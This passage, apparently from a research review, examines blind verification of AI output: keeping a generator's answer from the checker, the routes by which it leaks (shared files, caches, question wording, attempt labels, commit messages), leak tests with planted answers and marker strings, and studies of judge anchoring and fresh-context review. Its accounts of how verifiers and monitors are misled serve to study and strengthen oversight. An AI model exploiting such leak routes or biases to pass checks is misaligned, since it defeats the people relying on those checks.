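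Sion and April tested their approach on three small services with 46 planted faults. The agents that built the services had written correct programs, but their tests missed subtle interactions between operations. A verifier in a fresh context detected more faults than the builders' tests did, but a few of its expected results were wrong. Using another company's model as the verifier did not catch any more. The framework also includes a phase in which the verifier reads the code, so the gain over the builders' tests cannot be credited to blindness alone.

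Coverage and mutation scores can predict how well tests catch real bugs, but this depends on the code that the test writer saw. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), a companion to their study of buggy code, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen analysed about 100,000 tests from the same 13 settings. When the tests came from repaired code, models with higher branch coverage or mutation scores also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 for each measure. Each correlation rests on only 13 data points, and the relationship was weak among tests from a single model. When the tests came from buggy code, coverage was almost no help in predicting which tests caught bugs. Mutation testing did not apply, because it uses only tests that the program passes, which excludes the tests that expose its bug.

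A count of killed mutants can also be misleading. A test writer who mistakenly counted positions from 1 would expect 4 for [1, 2, 4, 3, 5], and this test would fail every faulty version of `can_arrange` and every correct one too. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting two measures together, using a set of programs known to be correct and another known to be faulty:

false rejections = correct programs that fail the tests / all correct programs

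fault detection = faulty programs that fail the tests / all faulty programs

The mistaken test scores 100% on both. A good set of tests has few false rejections and high fault detection.

### Two formal specifications

Tests and second programs cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A formal specification states the requirement in logic, for every possible input, and a program called a solver can check results against it. But someone first has to translate the requirement from ordinary language, and a model that does this can make mistakes.

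For `can_arrange`, let a be the list, r the result, and D(i) the statement that there is a drop at position i. A correct specification is

(D(r), and no i > r has D(i)) or (r = −1, and no i has D(i)).

Dai and colleagues had the model Qwen3.6-Flash translate the task 30 times. Its most common answer, given 8 times, in effect shortened the second half to "r = −1", which permits −1 for any list. The correct version appeared only 5 times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one. The faulty program above would then have passed, since its answer of −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] satisfies the shortened formula.

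One method has the model write the specification in two different formal languages and accepts a result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. For each task, an algorithm builds the vocabulary of each language by cutting the same ten first drafts into fragments in a different way. One language might have a single expression for "if p, then …", while the other has separate expressions for "if …, then …" and for p. Both can express every draft, but the model cannot turn one version into the other by swapping words, so it has to work out the structure again. This should make it less likely to repeat a mistake.

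Dai and colleagues tested this by counting how often two wrong specifications were equivalent to each other. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks that includes `can_arrange`, this happened in 25.23% of pairs within one language and 21.88% of pairs across two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the figures were 10.07% and 5.72%. Using a second language reduced shared errors by about 13% on the first set and 43% on the second. Both versions still depend on the same ten drafts, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the drafts had been adequate.

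On HumanEval+, the accepted specifications that allowed the correct results rejected 98.6% of faulty programs, while those from the best alternative method rejected 92.8%. On LiveCodeBench, the gap was wider, at 96.2% against 78.3%. However, the method accepted a specification for only 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. Many of the accepted specifications were also not fully correct. Between 44% and 69% of those for HumanEval+, depending on the model, passed the strictest standard, which also counts a solver timeout on a correct result as a failure. A team could use the method to find specifications worth reviewing, but a person would still need to review them.

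### When the specification is ambiguous or wrong

All these methods treat the specification as correct. If it is ambiguous, two independent readers may choose different meanings, and the mismatch can reveal the problem. Another HumanEval+ task is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The description does not cover the case where the word to look for is empty, so only the person who set the task can decide which answer is right. When Dai and colleagues had a model formalise the task directly, 13 of its 22 valid attempts answered "true" and a group of only 2 answered "false". In one of the two special languages, 8 of 10 attempts answered "false", while in the other all 10 answered "true".

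If both readers interpret a specification the same way, their results will match even when the specification is wrong. Suppose a customer wanted `can_arrange` to find the first drop in a list, but the specification said "largest position" where it should have said "smallest". A careful test writer and a second programmer would both look for the last drop, two formal translations would both describe it, and a program that returned it would pass every check. As dscherm writes, "a vague or wrong spec earns a confident pass on the wrong thing". The blind test writer in Themis can hand a requirement back to a person if it sees no way to test it. That catches requirements such as "the program should be user-friendly", but not a clear instruction to return the wrong position.

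Sion and April use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what the specification states, and they argue that no check against the specification can close it. In their framework, a person approves a list of the software's required guarantees before any code is written. The verifier adds ambiguities to this list as open questions instead of resolving them. In their example, a rule lets users read only the documents they own, and the open question is whether an administrator may read every document.

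## How is the answer kept from the checker, and how does it leak?

The checks described so far work only if the checker has no access to the generator's answer. A *leak* is any route by which that answer, or a hint of it, reaches the checker. A leak can be obvious, such as a summary pasted into the wrong prompt, but it can also come from something people may not think of as the answer, such as the wording of a question, an old score or a file in a shared folder.

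### Building the separation

The safest way to prepare the checker's input is to start with nothing and add only what the task needs. To answer "What was revenue in 2025, in millions of dollars?", the checker needs the filing, the question, a format for its reply and permission to abstain. It does not need the summary, the number of attempts the summary took or the reason someone wants the figure checked. Starting with the generator's full record and deleting the sensitive parts is riskier, because missing even one can spoil the check.

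*Blind Oracle*, a published design pattern for software that verifies AI output, builds this rule into the structure of the program. The function that works out the expected answer has no parameter for the draft, so a programmer cannot pass the draft to it by accident. A separate function reads the draft later. Applied to the filing, the order is:

```
expected = answer_from_evidence(question, filing)
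save(expected)
observed = extract_answer(draft)
verdict = compare(expected, observed)
```

This pattern hides the generator's reasoning from the checker as well as its draft, because a working note such as "revenue is 48.3, from the table on page 12" reveals the figure just as the draft summary would.

Leaving the generator's answer out of the checker's parameters does not stop the checker from opening a file that contains it. The checker therefore also needs a new session, with no memory of the generator's conversation, and its own working folder containing only copies of the permitted files. Saving the checker's answer before the comparer runs prevents the checker from revising it to match the generator's. If one model has to both generate and check in a single session, *Blind Oracle* recommends working out the expected answer before reading the draft, but concedes that such a system cannot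 be fully independent.

A log lets someone confirm afterwards that the separation held. *Blind Oracle* lists eight entries for such a log, including the question, both answers, the comparison rule and whether the checker could see the draft when it answered. But the sample code always writes "false" for that last entry, so the entry records the intended design, not what the checker received. Better evidence would be the exact text sent to the checker, a list of the files it could open, the results of its searches and the time it saved its answer.

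### Hints in the questions

In a question-based check, the questions have to pass from the generator's side to the checker. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, deals with a similar problem in protecting private data. One agent can read a private project but has no network access. It sends written requests to a second agent, which searches the web and should be able to reveal only what those requests contain. In a blind check, with A for the generator's output, Q for the questions and C for the checker's answers, the corresponding ideal is

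A → Q → C,

meaning that, for a given set of documents, A can influence C only through Q. The checker then cannot learn more about the output than the questions reveal. This holds only if the designers count or rule out every other route, and *L3M* includes the length, number and timing of messages among them. The number of questions can matter in a blind check too. If a summary mentions three lawsuits and the question writer asks about each one, a checker that sees the whole list can count them before it reaches "How many lawsuits are pending?"

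A question can also assume part of the answer. In the filing example, the summary wrongly reported that the board had approved a merger. Suppose the summary had also given a date, 12 March, and the question writer asked, "When did the board approve the merger?" If the filing says that the board rejected the merger on 12 March, a checker looking for a date may answer "12 March". That matches the date in the summary, so the comparison misses the false claim that the board approved the merger.

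Something like this may have happened in the MARCH example about parkinsonism on Guadeloupe, where the Checker confirmed both ends of the range "52–59%" although the two figures describe different groups of patients. The Proposer had asked for the "lower percentage range" and then the "upper percentage range" of patients with hallucinations. From either question, the Checker could infer that a range exists.

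In its evidence lines, the Checker names the group behind each figure but describes the two figures as the lower and upper figures for the syndrome as a whole. It in effect recreated the generator's mistake by combining the two groups' figures.

This is an interpretation of the published transcript. Li and colleagues present the case to show how the steps fit together and do not discuss the range. They did not repeat the check with different questions, so the Checker might have combined the figures even with different questions. The transcript also omits most of the documents' text, so a document could contain a range after all.

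A more neutral question would be "What percentage of patients had hallucinations? If the documents give separate figures for different groups, list each figure with its group." A checker could then answer 52% for one group and 59% for the other, and a comparer could see that neither figure describes all patients. This would require dropping the rule that every answer is a single number.

### Scores and labels attached to the work

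Many systems label work as it moves between steps, for example with an attempt number, an earlier score or a note that a previous check failed. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such labels affect models that grade text. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. There were five texts each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions.

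The judges received the text with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality, but the prompt presented it as genuine. The researchers made 192,000 calls and obtained 185,271 usable scores. The table compares the last of these conditions with the first.

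| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 points |

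The drop in the average score was statistically detectable for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though for some it was tiny. The two increases in the share of texts passed could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show whether the earlier score alone caused the drop, because the prompt also added the attempt number. In one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the attempt number and earlier score. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 barely changed how likely GPT-4.1 was to answer 4 or 5.

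Telling the model to ignore the label did not reliably work. On a summarization task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt and by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better in a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories, with or without a wrong label presented as the earlier verdict. The wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that leaving out irrelevant history is the most direct safeguard.

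These judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and they were not blind checkers because they could see the text they were grading. The result is still relevant to blind checks because a blind checker can receive the same kinds of label. If a system repeats a question after a mismatch and adds "second attempt", that label can reveal that the checker's first answer disagreed with the generator's. A repeated question should therefore be identical to the original.

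### Data fields that slip through

Sometimes designers know which field to hide, but it leaks anyway. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a set of 2,526 bibliographic records for testing tools that detect fake citations. Some records are genuine, and others contain invented or altered details. The researchers wanted to hide web addresses so that a tool could not just test the link instead of checking the citation, but more than a fifth of the records still include one.

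To hide the address, the program removed it from each record before passing the record to a tool, but the stored files still contained it. A script for resuming interrupted runs read those files directly, so some prompts included the address.

Kim and colleagues had kept the individual predictions, so they could count the exposed records. The worst-affected row of their main results had 7 out of 1,119. They estimate that even if every exposed verdict had flipped, the false positive rate, the share of genuine references that a tool wrongly flags, could have changed by less than one percentage point. The estimate depends on how many of the exposed records were genuine references. The set contained 513 genuine references, so the rate could change by just under one point if five of the seven were genuine, and by 1.4 points if all seven were. Either change is small compared with the differences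 between models, whose false positive rates ranged from 5% to 70%.

Kim and colleagues now remove the address when the program constructs a record, so every script receives the version without it. In other blind checks, it is also safer to make one clean copy of the evidence and give the checker access only to that copy than to filter the original each time a program reads it.

### Files, notes and caches

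When an agent can open files, its prompt no longer shows everything it might have seen. In Song's comparison of reviewers from different developers, GPT-5.4 ran inside Codex CLI, a coding agent that can read files in its working folder. Song has no record of which folder that was, so the reviewer may have had access to the list of planted errors it was supposed to find. None of its findings mentions the list or its labels, but Song acknowledges that this does not rule out access.

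Incomplete records caused other problems in the same study. Song did not record the prompts given to the reviewers that used the generator's own model, and their raw replies do not exist. In one set of 30 reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the whole set. A log of the prompts, the replies and the files the reviewers could read would have shown what the reviewers were given and whether their output had been edited.

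A shared folder can reveal the answer even if nobody put the finished output there. The generator may have left notes beside the filing, or an earlier draft under a name like "summary_old". If a search index covers the whole folder, it may return the draft as a source, and the checker would then cite the generator's own sentence as evidence. Searching with the generator's wording leaks the answer more subtly. A search for "revenue of 48.3 million" favours passages that contain 48.3, whatever that number refers to, so the checker should search with the neutral question instead.

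Caches, which store earlier results to save time, can leak the answer even if the checker can't see the generator's files. If the system stores replies by question and the generator has already asked "What was revenue in 2025?", the checker may get the generator's old reply instead of working out its own, and the two answers will match because they are the same reply. Giving each role its own cache prevents this.

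Code repositories can also leak the answer through their history of changes. A developer or coding agent writes a short commit message for each change, and a message such as "can_arrange now returns the first drop" reveals to a blind test writer how the generator interpreted the specification. Documentation generated automatically from the code can present its bugs as requirements. A blind test writer should get an export of the specification and the public interface, without the history, the code or anything generated from the code.

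### Testing for leaks

One way to test for leaks is to plant a wrong answer in the generator's output and see whether the checker's answers move towards it. *Blind Oracle* includes a small test of this type, in which the question is which operator is named in a company filing. One draft gives the right name, "Eastern Pacific Holdings", and the other gives "Western Atlantic Holdings". The expected answer should stay the same for both drafts while the verdict changes. However, the sample code takes the expected answer from a fixed table, so it could not have changed, and a useful test has to run the real checker.

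Since models vary from run to run and make mistakes of their own, the test needs a baseline. If w is the planted answer, the effect of a leak is

P(checker answers w, with w in the draft) − P(checker answers w, without w in the draft).

In the filing example, one of the checker's three replies gave 31 shops, the figure for the start of the year, on its own. If someone then planted 31 in the summary and the checker gave 31 again, that one reply would not prove a leak, because the checker might have given 31 anyway. If the checker gave 31 clearly more often over many runs with the planted figure than without it, that would suggest a leak.

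Some planted answers reveal leaks better than others. If the summary says that revenue was 91.7 million, a number found nowhere in the filing, and the checker repeats it, the answer has almost certainly leaked. But a checker that must cite its evidence may see 91.7 and not use it. A wrong figure that does appear in the filing, such as the 31 shops, is more likely to expose a weak hint, because the checker can find a passage that seems to support it.

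Running the test in two stages helps show how the answer leaks. In the first stage, the tester changes the draft but gives the checker the same questions as before, so any change in the checker's answers must come from files, caches or labels. In the second stage, the question writer also works from the altered draft. If the checker's answers change only at this stage, the wording of the questions is the likely cause. A test that finds no leak limits how large one could be but does not rule it out. For example, if the checker never repeats the planted answer in 100 independent trials, the true rate of repetition could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

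An easier test uses marker strings. The tester puts a different random string in each place the checker should not see, such as the draft, the generator's notes and its cache, then searches the checker's log for them. A string in the log shows that there was a leak and where it came from. The search should cover what the checker received as well as what it wrote, since a model can read a string without repeating it. Kim and colleagues put marker strings in HALLMARK to find out whether a model had memorized the data during training, and none of the published predictions contains one. Marker strings detect copied text, but they would not have detected the words "lower" and "upper" in the MARCH questions.

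To test the wording of the questions, someone can rewrite them without presuppositions and see whether the answers change. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) uses a language model to do this. Its example is the claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928", which an ordinary question writer might turn into "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" The rewritten questions are, in order, whether there was an Oscar in 1928, whether a Bollywood film won it, and which film it was. The first Oscars were awarded in 1929, so the answer to the first question is enough to show that the claim is false. In the merger example, the equivalent questions would be whether the board voted on a merger, what it decided, and when.

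Roy Dipta and Ferraro found that rewriting questions to remove presuppositions did not reliably improve accuracy. They tested three prompts on claims from biomedical research and from Wikipedia. Compared with ordinary questions, the rewritten ones raised accuracy by 0 to 1.0 percentage points on the full biomedical set. On the Wikipedia set, accuracy fell by 0.3 and 1.8 points with two prompts and rose by 0.5 with the third. The verifier received the claim along with the questions, so the results do not show how much rewriting would help a blind checker, which receives only the questions. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

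*Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes a model worse at answering questions in general. The paper's prompt for checking them accepts only "true" or "false". A blind check should also allow "cannot answer", so that the checker does not have to guess about an assumption the documents never mention.

### When a question has too little context

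Removing every hint from a question can leave it ambiguous and cause a false mismatch, as with the bar exam question that did not mention Beijing.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes the same problem in fact-checking. One example is a sentence about John Smith, who supported government regulations as a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles. A system that shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although the original sentence was right. Missing context can also produce a false match. If a system shortens a sentence about Stephen Miller, "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", to say only that Miller has been described as an architect, an article about a John Miller who designs buildings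 would seem to confirm it.

Not all missing context matters, so Metropolitansky and Larson propose judging it by its effect on the verdict. A model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence and reaches a verdict on each version separately. If the verdicts differ, the shorter version left out something important. Metropolitansky and Larson also compare the evidence, since both versions can be supported for different reasons, as in the Miller case. A blind check could do the same by asking a short and a full version of each question and comparing the checker's answers and sources.

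But the full version brings back the risk of a leak, because some of the added context may come from the generator's output. A question writer can decide what to include by checking where each detail came from. Details from the user's request or the documents, such as the company's name and the financial year, are mostly safe because they existed before the output. A detail found only in the output, such as "after the board approved the merger", is itself a claim and should get its own question. Metropolitansky and Larson's system often puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A question writer could mark added details the same way in its log, to help a reviewer tell whether a mismatch came from the answer or the question.

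Extra detail in a question can also stop a checker from recognizing the right passage. If a filing mentions only "Dr Smith" and the question asks about "Dr John Smith", a strict checker may abstain even though both names refer to the same person. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a study of fact-checking models, includes a similar case in its instructions to human annotators, which list a verdict as open to debate when a statement gives a person's full name and the document does not.

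Sometimes no wording is both clear and neutral. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence that credits AI with advances in clean energy and farming at two companies. It could mean that both companies made progress in both fields or that each made progress in only one. If the context doesn't show which is meant, their system labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a similar option, "Cannot be decontextualized". A question writer in a blind check needs this option too, so that it can list the sentence as unchecked and leave it to a human reader instead of choosing one meaning and sending the checker a question that the generator's sentence may not answer.

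## Does hiding the answer make the check better?

A fair test of hiding the answer would change only what the checker can see. In the filing example, one model would answer "What was revenue in 2025, in millions of dollars?" from the same filing many times, with the summary in its prompt in half of the runs. Researchers would then count how many wrong figures the model caught in each condition and how many right ones it flagged by mistake.

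Most experiments that hide the answer from the verifier also change the instructions, the number of model calls or the model itself, and any of these could explain a better score. The evidence for code is fairly direct, since models that saw a buggy method wrote more tests that counted the buggy behavior as correct than models that did not see it. For facts in ordinary text, the evidence starts with a 2023 experiment.

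### Four ways to question a draft

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions that test the draft, answer those questions and revise the draft. In their example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but the model answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with Chicago, so it leaves her out of the final version.

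The main experiments used one model, Llama 65B, for every role. It had no documents to consult and answered the questions from what it had learned in training. This differs from checking a summary against a filing, where the checker sees both the right figure and the draft's figure, and either can influence its answer.

The four variants of the method differ in what the model sees when it answers the questions.

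| Variant | What the model sees when it answers a question |
|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers, but not the draft |
| Factored | One question |
| Factor-and-revise | One question, after which a separate prompt compares the answer with the draft |

In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in its prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected that seeing the draft would make the model likely to repeat its false statements. The two-step variant removes the draft before the model answers the questions. The factored variant also has the model answer each question in a separate prompt.

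In all four variants, the model sees the draft again when it writes the final version. Factor-and-revise adds a comparer before that step.

The paper's example of this comparison shows how easily it can go wrong. The draft mentions "the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas", the question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. According to the paper, the comparer should report an inconsistency. But both dates are right, because they refer to different events. Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845.

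### Separating the effect of hiding from the effect of asking

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the variants on four tasks. Two asked for lists, one based on the database Wikidata (such as politicians born in Boston) and the other on Wikipedia's categories (such as Mexican animated horror films). Both were scored by precision, the share of listed names that are right. The third task, MultiSpanQA, has 418 factual questions with several short answers each. Its score, F1, combines precision with recall, the share of the right answers that the model gave. The fourth task was to write biographies, which were scored by the percentage of facts that an automatic fact-checker found supported.

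| | Wikidata lists | Wikipedia category lists | MultiSpanQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without questions | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not reported | not reported |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor-and-revise | not reported | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of asking questions at all, since the model can still see its draft in the joint variant. The difference between the joint and two-step variants is the closest measure of the effect of hiding the draft, though not an exact one, because the prompts are also arranged differently. The model, the task and the general procedure stay the same.

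On the Wikidata lists, asking questions raised precision by 12 points, and hiding the draft raised it by another 7. On the category lists, the gains were 3 and 6 points. Answering each question separately had little consistent effect, lowering precision by 4 points on the Wikidata lists and raising it by 1 on the category lists.

For the other two tasks, the only comparison is between the joint and factored variants, and the factored variant both hides the draft and separates the questions. Together these changes added 0.02 on MultiSpanQA, while asking questions added 0.07. Precision stayed at 0.50, and the gain came from recall, which rose from 0.42 to 0.46. So the model recovered some right answers that it had missed or discarded in the joint variant, but it did not become more careful on this task.

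On the biographies, asking questions added 4.9 points, hiding the original answer and answering the questions separately added 2.9, and the explicit comparison added 7.7. About half of the improvement came from the step that uses both answers, so a blind answer helps little without a careful comparison with the original.

The scores do not show how much each version left out. The draft biographies contained 16.6 facts on average, and the factored versions 11.7. Multiplying the fact counts by the scores gives rough estimates of how many facts were supported. The drafts had about 9.3 supported facts and 7.3 unsupported ones, the joint versions 7.8 and 5.0, the factored versions 7.5 and 4.2, and the factor-and-revise versions 8.8 and 3.5. Compared with the joint versions, hiding the draft removed about 0.8 unsupported facts and 0.3 supported ones per biography. The explicit comparison in factor-and-revise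 then restored most of the supported facts lost from the drafts.

### How firm the numbers are

The list tasks are small. The Wikidata task had 56 questions, and the model gave only a few names for each, so the paper's averages can be converted back into approximate totals.

| | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without questions | 33 | 165 | 0.17 |
| Joint | 23 | 55 | 0.29 |
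| Two-step | 21 | 38 | 0.36 |
| Factored | 21 | 44 | 0.32 |

Asking questions removed about 110 wrong names and 10 right ones. Hiding the draft removed another 17 wrong names and 2 right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues give no margin of error, but if each name were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between 0.29 and 0.36 would be about 8 points, which is larger than the difference. The same caution applies to the gap between two-step and factored, a difference of six names.

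The category lists have a different problem. At least one of the numbers reported for the two-step variant must be wrong, because the paper gives averages of 0.50 right names and 0.52 wrong ones per question, which would make precision 0.49, but it reports a precision of 0.21.

The model did better on all four tasks when it answered without the draft. That consistency is some evidence of a real effect, and it is more convincing than the size of the improvement. Still, if each task were a coin toss, all four would favor hiding the draft one time in sixteen.

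Extra reasoning alone does not seem to explain the gains. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B Chat to reason step by step before answering, its scores fell slightly on all four tasks. This is only indirect evidence, since the gains came from a different model and a different style of prompt.

All of these models are old by now, so the experiment can't show how much removing the draft would help today. The benefit could be smaller, because a current model repeats itself less crudely than Llama 65B did. It could also be larger, if better writing makes a wrong draft more persuasive.

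### When the question gives the claim away

Another comparison in the same paper, run on the category lists, tests the wording of questions more directly. It used three kinds of question: a fixed template ("Does X answer the question?", where X is a name from the draft), yes-or-no questions that the model wrote itself, and open questions such as "Where was X born?"

| Type of question | Precision, draft visible (joint) | Precision, draft hidden (factored) |
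|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes-or-no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

A yes-or-no question shows the checker the draft's claim even when the draft is hidden. Replacing yes-or-no questions with open ones improved results by 3 points when the draft was hidden. The change made no difference when the checker could see the draft, as one would expect if the draft had already revealed the claim.

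This pattern fits the idea that the answer has to be hidden from the verifier in both the draft and the wording of the question. But the set had only 55 questions, and yes-or-no questions differ from open ones in other ways. A model can answer "yes" without recalling the name or place that an open question would require. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims phrased as yes-or-no questions, whether or not they were true.

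The model also often gave correct answers about facts it had gotten wrong in its draft. Only about 17% of the names in its Wikidata lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since a correct answer may show that a name doesn't belong on the list. Still, they suggest why asking verification questions helps even without hiding the draft. A model listing politicians from Boston keeps adding plausible names, but it does better when it only has to say where one person was born.

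### A trained checker with no sighted counterpart

The gains reported for MARCH, the training method discussed in earlier sections, are much larger than those reported for Chain-of-Verification. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with MARCH, and the model's average score on two sets of tests for unsupported statements rose from 55.2% to about 75%. They present the blind Checker as the reason the method works, but their experiments do not test that explanation.

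In every published comparison, the Checker works without seeing the response. The comparisons change the reward, for example by penalizing a response according to its share of wrong claims instead of failing it for a single one. They also vary the base model, the prompting style, the minimum number of questions, and whether training updates the model on the Solver's output alone or on the Checker's output as well.

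No one has yet compared MARCH's model with a second one trained in the same way, with the same documents, questions and reward, but with the Solver's response included in the Checker's prompt. If the second model improved just as much, the gains would be due to the training and the claim-by-claim questions. Without that comparison, MARCH is evidence that a system with a blind checker can work well, but we don't know how much the blindness contributes.

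### A new session with the work in view

Song tested fresh-context review, which provides weaker separation than a blind check. The study is useful because many people assume a new session makes a reviewer independent.

The material was ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean and all written by one model, listed in the run logs as Claude Opus 4.6. Song had five errors planted in each of the 30 pieces, 150 in total, and ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions. A program then matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. F1 again combines precision, here the share of findings that match a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors found.

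| Reviewer | Session | Original request shown? | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The one that produced the work | Yes | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review | The one that produced the work | Yes | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | Yes | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | No | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | New | Yes | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | New | No | 32.1% | 39.8% |
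| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | Yes | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | No | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | Yes | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | No | 27.0% | 23.9% |

Fresh-context review scored 28.6% and review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fresh reviewer found slightly fewer of the planted errors but scored higher because it made fewer claims that matched none of them. The overlap between the errors found in the new and original sessions was about 60%, as high as the overlap between repeated reviews under a single condition.

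Even this small difference combines two changes, because the fresh reviewer saw neither the conversation nor the original request. In the third row of the table, reviewers in a new session that kept the request scored 23.8%. That is 3.3 points lower than with the conversation included, and 4.8 points lower than with the request also removed. Neither comparison isolates a single change, because the reviewers in the third row also ran as sub-agents with a slightly different prompt.

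An earlier report by Song found a significant advantage for the fresh session, based on only the first of three runs. Fresh-context review scored 37.2% in that run, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. A team that tries a new checking arrangement once and likes the result could easily make the same mistake.

Withholding the request also had no clear effect on reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4's score changed by −0.2 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by +2.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by +3.0. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash falls to +0.9 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. Although GPT-5.4's average barely changed, its score without the request fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts.

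Song's restricted reviewers saw the answer but not the task. This is almost the reverse of a blind check, in which the checker works from the task without seeing the answer. A reviewer who doesn't know what a function was supposed to do can still spot a crash or a contradiction, but can't tell whether the function solves the right problem.

### Two reviews by different models

The largest difference in Song's study came from replacing one of two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review. One fresh-context review by each model, both without the request, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

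GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer, so this result may not be due to independence. To check, the mixed pair also has to be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work where this was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that was not significant. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

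The headline comparison uses the best of three runs on each side. Across those runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song also tested public data from an older benchmark of errors in model responses, where the mixed pair was ahead by only 0.5 points, a difference not distinguishable from zero.

Song lists several weaknesses in the scoring. A program matched findings to the planted mistakes, and nobody checked the matches by hand. A finding that points to the right line can get credit even if it describes a different problem, and a real mistake that nobody planted counts as a false positive. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-context reviews were in English, but the program works partly by matching words to Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted what those reviews found.

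The study undermines the assumption that clearing the conversation gets most of the benefit. It did not test whether a blind checker would have done better, because every reviewer saw the finished work.

### Verifiers that solve the problem with the answer in view

Some verifiers work out their own answer even though they can see someone else's. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 15 models. Each model solved problems and judged the solutions of all the others. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning in ordinary language. A verifier received the problem and a complete solution, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

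Seeing an answer does not always pull a verifier towards it. These verifiers rarely rejected right solutions to easy problems, but they did so more often on harder ones. One cause, shown in their written reasoning, is that they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When their own solution was wrong, they rejected the right one for not matching it. According to a language model that examined the reasoning, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections in the hard group contained a mistake of this kind.

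Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong solution when a stronger model had written it. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as verifier, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so the difference is not simply due to the stronger model's mistakes coming from harder problems.

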